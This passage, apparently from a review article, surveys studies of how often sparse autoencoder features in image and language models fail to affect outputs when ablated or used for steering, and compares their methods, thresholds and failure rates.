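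The table gives averages over the eight features. Sharma measured the effect of suppressing a feature relative to the autoencoder's full reconstruction, so the effect doesn't include the reconstruction error.

| Edit | Fall in the true class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature in its strongest patch | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |
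| Blur the strongest patch | 0.478 | 1.5% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.080 | 0.5% |
| Blur the 3 × 3 patches around the strongest one | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random 3 × 3 region | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Self-repair is a poor explanation for the small effect of suppression, because only the averaging step and the classifier come after this layer. Sharma attributes the small effect to the evidence for each class being spread over many features and places. An autoencoder can also split one concept into several similar features. If it split c1 in the running example into 20 near-copies of 0.1 units each, removing one would lower the output by only 0.2, although c1 as a whole contributes 4.

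The random feature is a weak control because most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive on any given image. The blurred regions are a better comparison, but a 3 × 3 blur hides up to 18% of the image and removes all the information the network could use there.

The two kinds of edit gave very different results for the feature for flap track fairings, the pods under an airliner's wing. Blurring the region around it changed 54% of the predictions, the most for any of the eight features, while suppressing it everywhere lowered the logit by only 0.012, the least of the eight. Across all eight features, the rank correlation between the drop in the logit after the larger blur and the drop after suppression is about −0.07. Eight features are too few to establish a pattern, but here the place where a feature was active was a much better guide to what mattered to the prediction than the feature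 itself.

### Input features and output features

A feature in a language model can be easy to interpret from the words that activate it or from the words it makes the model produce. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both. They sampled 100 features from each layer, for a total of 2,600 from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B.

For each feature, they first multiplied its direction by the model's output matrix, as if the direction were a final activation. This gives every word a logit, and the 20 highest words form the feature's word list. They then calculated two scores:

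- The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are on the list.
- The *output score* measures how much steering promotes the list. They added the feature at high strength while the model read "In my experience," and found the listed word that the model now ranked highest. The score is the increase in (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability for the top listed word.

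Features in early layers had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third of the layers the pattern was reversed, and in the middle layers both scores were low. Only a few features scored high on both.

One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. The few features that scored high on both often promoted words that commonly follow their main word, rather than the main word itself. For example, steering with a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses".

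About 60% of the features had output scores below 0.01. When Arad and colleagues dropped these, the average number of listed words in a steered text rose by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. Dropping the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

They also tested the filter on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAE features had performed poorly at steering. Features with output scores of at least 0.1 did two to three times as well as the benchmark's published results for SAEs. Much of that gain did not come from the filter, because their own run without it already beat the published results.

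| Steering method on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, published result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Against the unfiltered run, the filter improved the score by a factor of 1.9 in layer 20 and 1.2 in layer 31.

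A feature with a low output score can still affect the model. At high strength, the "primary" feature made the model write "school" over and over, a large effect but not on the listed words. A feature in an early layer may also matter because later layers use it to compute something else. The 60% are therefore features that lack one expected kind of effect when tested with one prompt.

### Predicting an ablation from a discovery score

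Researchers usually find the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking those with the highest statistical scores of this kind is not the best way to choose features for steering. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether such scores predict the effects of interventions. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and arithmetic.

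They compared two predictions of how removing a feature would change the log-probability of the answer. The *probe* prediction comes from a linear regression of the log-probability on the feature's activation across prompts, so it needs only observation. The *attribution* comes from the gradient:

attribution = average over prompts of (edit · gradient of the output).

Removing a feature with activation z and direction d means adding −zd, so at a single position the attribution is the gradient × input score with its sign reversed.

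In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter the size. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it is only an illustration.

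Among the single-feature ablations that had any effect, the attribution correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

The probe appears to do worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. Their probe read only the last position in the prompt, so it predicted no change for any feature that was never active there. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the features chosen by the discovery method had a noticeable attribution but a probe prediction of roughly zero. Probes that averaged over all positions fixed most of this problem but still overestimated the effects. For small steering edits, the original probe's coefficients were typically more than 100 times the measured effect.

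The choice of score also changes which features a researcher would pick. Among the features that the discovery method selected, the one ranked first by attribution had the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task. The feature ranked first by the discovery method's own score had the largest effect in 3 combinations, and the one ranked first by the probe's coefficient did in 1.

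Attribution's win isn't surprising, since it approximates the effect itself. But when Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activation, the measured effect per unit usually differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. The observational scores' poor performance is the more useful result. Guo and colleagues prove that such scores can't in general determine an intervention's effect if the edit moves the activation in a direction that the observed inputs never vary along, as in the earlier example of a fourth number that is always zero.

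### One feature with many effects

Even when removing a feature changes the output, the change may differ from prompt to prompt. Hoang and colleagues measured this in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with three types of autoencoder that each had about 65,000 features. They removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in every word's logit as a vector Δ. To measure how well the changes agree, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of contexts:

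agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over i ≠ j.

A value near 1 means removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction. Where agreement was low, they checked for other regular patterns, such as changes that all lie in a space of a few dimensions.

The researchers tested features from two kinds of task. The first required the model to follow the prompt, for example by copying an earlier word, applying a made-up rule or translating. For these tasks, they kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. The second required the model to recall which country a city is in, and they used a search to pick the features that could change the answer.

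| Features | Number tested | One consistent direction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-following tasks, all three autoencoders | 239 | 3 |
| City facts, ReLU autoencoder | 7,715 | 5 |
| City facts, TopK autoencoder | 1,167 | 14 |
| City facts, Matryoshka autoencoder | 1,750 | 6 |

The 239 prompt-following features include repeats, because the same feature can appear in several tasks. Depending on the autoencoder, 14% to 36% of the city features had a looser kind of order, in which their effects mostly stayed within a few dimensions or varied in a few dimensions around an average. This was true of only three of the 239 prompt-following features.

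Hoang and colleagues have a good explanation for the inconsistency. Suppose a feature helps the model copy words. Removing it lowers the logit of "apple" in one prompt and of "car" in another. The feature did the same job both times, but the two changes are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. A feature can therefore have strong effects even if they are inconsistent. However, someone who knows what the feature responds to, and even that it matters, may still be unable to predict which words will change when it is removed.

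### Features that do change the output

Hoang and colleagues also removed whole groups of the prompt-following features at the last position in the prompt. They used only questions that the model normally answers correctly. As a control, they removed 20 other groups of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly.

| Task and autoencoder | Features removed | Accuracy afterwards | Control groups |
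|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a label given in the prompt, TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying a made-up rule, Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Copying a word, TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Copying a word, ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

The first two rows are strong evidence that a few SAE features can control a behaviour. Hoang and colleagues chose the features by when they were active, not by their effects, so in this case activation was a good guide to their effects. They did not test whether people could describe these features. Features that are active on nearly every example could encode something more basic that every output depends on, like the always-active concepts in FaCT, although the matched controls make this less likely. The result also depends heavily on the autoencoder, since removing the ReLU autoencoder's copying features hardly affected the same model.

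The strength of a feature's activation can also predict how much its removal matters. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, removed 57 features of an autoencoder trained on Pythia-410M, a small language model, in 303 separate ablations. The rank correlation between a feature's activation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence caused by removing it was 0.896. A measure that also uses the model's sensitivity did better still, at 0.997:

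predicted divergence = ½ Δhᵀ G Δh,

where Δh is the edit and G describes how strongly the output responds to small changes in each direction.

The 0.896 correlation is good evidence against the idea that strongly active features are mostly like grass in the running example, which is highly expressed but has no effect. It is weaker evidence about coherence, because a feature's activation determines how long the edit is, and longer edits usually do more damage in any direction. It would help to know the correlation for random directions removed in the same amounts. Picozzi also didn't compare effects with how clear the features look. The result comes from one autoencoder and covers any change to the output, including changes unrelated to a feature's description.

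### Features that stay silent

Removing a feature changes nothing if the feature is inactive when its concept is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such cases in a toy network that compresses 32 known concepts into eight hidden numbers and learned to represent 22 of them. Bal trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the hidden layer, one good and one deliberately degraded, and matched each of the 22 concepts to the SAE feature with the closest direction. Bal called a match *inert* if the feature was never active in 500 inputs that contained the concept.

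In the good autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matches were inert, while 17 were inert in the degraded one. The paper's abstract describes the 17 as matches that had passed the usual test, a cosine of at least 0.90 between the two directions. But its detailed results mention only one that passed, and only about a tenth of the concepts passed in that type of autoencoder, so most of the 17 were probably poor matches to begin with. When Bal retrained both autoencoders under stricter controls, 18 of the matches in the degraded one passed the test, and 3 of those 18 were inert.

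The two inert matches in the good autoencoder were inert even though their directions were almost perfect, with cosines above 0.999. The toy network had stored two concepts along the same line with opposite signs, which works well if they rarely occur together. The autoencoder learned one direction for both. Its features can't take negative values, so the feature was active for one concept and inactive for the other. Bal could still switch on the other concept by steering against the feature's direction. Removing the feature would therefore have no effect on that concept, but steering would have a strong and specific one.

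Bal also tried the method on one layer of GPT-2, with 83 concepts described by hand-written sentences. Only seven had a match with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of the seven was inert. This shows that inert matches can occur in a real language model. They could be very rare or make up most of the total, since the 95% confidence interval for one in seven runs from about 0.4% to 58%.

In a larger study, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured a milder version of the problem. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. They used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features with high automatic interpretability scores, 82 (6%) were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 (2%) on a fifth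 or fewer. The texts seem to have been fair tests, because people in a blind comparison rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of actual examples.

Tian and colleagues tested whether features activate, not how they affect the output, but a feature that often fails to activate when its concept is present also makes removal tests harder to interpret. If the feature is inactive on half of the inputs that contain its concept, removing it leaves the concept untouched in those inputs. Averaging the effect of removal over all inputs that contain the concept would then make the concept look less important than it is.

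### Features from a second training run

A feature could also reflect an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by training five autoencoders from different random starts on the same layer of an image network. Li matched their features by direction, removed a feature and its match separately, and compared the two changes in the network's output:

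error = |change from the match − change from the feature|² / |change from the feature|².

A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. The networks were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn an image into vectors that other programs can use.

| Network and layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) |
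| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) |

In each setting, Li also matched features to autoencoders whose directions stayed random throughout training, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed. Shuffling the matches among trained features gave no passes either.

Pointing in a similar direction was not enough. In DINOv2's layer 6, Li counted 512 pairs as strong matches because the two features had similar directions and responded to similar activations, but 208 of them failed. Li derives a formula that explains how this can happen. At the edited layer, the error is

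1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how well the features' activations agree across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1, c = 0.96 and ρ = 0.9, the error is 0.27, so a pair can fail even though every part of the comparison looks good. Li found that the error at the edited layer predicted whether a pair would pass at the output for about 99% of the pairs.

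The low figure for layer 6 may be partly due to its autoencoders, which had 552 features active at once on average, compared with 76 in the DINOv2 autoencoders that did best. An autoencoder that uses so many features has more ways to divide up the same activation.

A pass shows that a feature's effect is reproducible, but the effect may still be small. Li included features whose effect was as small as one ten-thousandth of the output's length. A feature that fails may have a large effect that the second autoencoder divides among several features. Li tried replacing the single matching feature with a combination of features, but this raised the number of passes only slightly.

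### Autoencoders with random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether an autoencoder needs learned features at all to score well on standard tests. They trained ordinary autoencoders on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- In the *frozen decoder* version, the feature directions stay at their random starting values, but the autoencoder can still learn when each feature is active.
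- In the *frozen encoder* version, the weights that determine when a feature is active stay random, apart from a learned threshold.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* version, the directions can move, but their cosine with the random start must stay at 0.8 or above.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, scored by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
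| Predicting labelled properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The test in the last row is the most relevant to causal use. It uses a search to choose a whole set of features to edit. In Hoang and colleagues' version, the search selected at least 2,828 features and as many as 12,900. Each layer of Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 dimensions, so even 2,828 random directions would span the whole layer. A good editing score is therefore weak evidence that any single direction is meaningful.

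Calling the directions "random" also overstates what the soft-frozen version shows, and this version came closest to the ordinary autoencoders on reconstruction and interpretability. If a direction's cosine with its starting direction is 0.8, up to 0.6 of its length can lie in a new, learned direction. That leaves ample room for it to pick up a concept. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training works similarly, by making small adjustments to random directions.

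A further test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. When the features varied realistically in frequency, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

Korznikov and colleagues scored whole dictionaries, while Li compared single features and found that no pair involving a random autoencoder passed. Both results can hold, because a dictionary of partly random directions can do well on a benchmark even if none of its features does the same thing as a feature in a trained dictionary.

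A different control would randomise the model's weights and train the autoencoder normally. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features looked as clear as a trained network's, the clarity would have to come from patterns in the inputs. Removing one of these features could still change the random network's output, so the size of an effect also needs a baseline for comparison.

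### Rates of little effect

The table collects the rates from these studies, stated as the share of features that failed each test.

| Study | Features tested | What counts as failing | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 8 chosen by hand, aircraft classifier | Removing the feature everywhere changes no prediction | 100% |
| Arad and colleagues | 6,800 sampled from all layers, Gemma-2 | Steering hardly promotes the feature's own word list (output score below 0.01) | About 60% |
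| Hoang and colleagues | 10,632 chosen for editing city facts, Gemma-2-2B | Removal has no single consistent direction of effect | 99.8% |
| Li | 2,560 matched pairs in each of three settings, DINOv2 and SigLIP | Removing the match doesn't reproduce the effect | 30%, 59% and 88% |
| Bal, good autoencoder | 22 matches, toy network | The feature is never active when the concept is present | 9% |
| Bal, degraded autoencoder | 22 matches, toy network | Same | 77% (17% of the 18 good matches in a second run) |
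| Bal, GPT-2 | 7 matches | Same | 14% |
| Tian and colleagues | 1,347 with high interpretability scores, Gemma-2-2B | The feature is active on at most half of similar texts | 6% |

Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they measure different things. Tian and colleagues, for example, didn't measure the output. A feature can also fail one test and pass another. One that helps the model copy words fails Hoang and colleagues' test because its effect depends on the word, but removing it along with four others can cut accuracy by a third. Bal's silent features fail the removal test completely but steer the model very well.

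The studies differ in their samples as well as their definitions. Arad and colleagues drew features at random from every layer, including early layers where a direct effect on the output is unlikely. Hoang and colleagues found their city features by searching for features that change the answer, so these should have larger effects than most. Tian and colleagues excluded nearly 80% of the features they sampled, mainly because these were too rare or weren't reliably active on shortened versions of their own examples.

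Each rate also depends on a chosen threshold. For DINOv2's layer 11, lowering Li's error limit from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the failure rate from 30% to 39%. Sharma's 100% would fall if one counted any logit drop larger than a random feature's.

A study could estimate how often clear features have little effect by taking a random sample of features that people find clear, removing each one alone, and counting how many change the output by less than a set amount. None of these studies did all of this. Sharma's came closest, but it used eight hand-picked features in one classifier.
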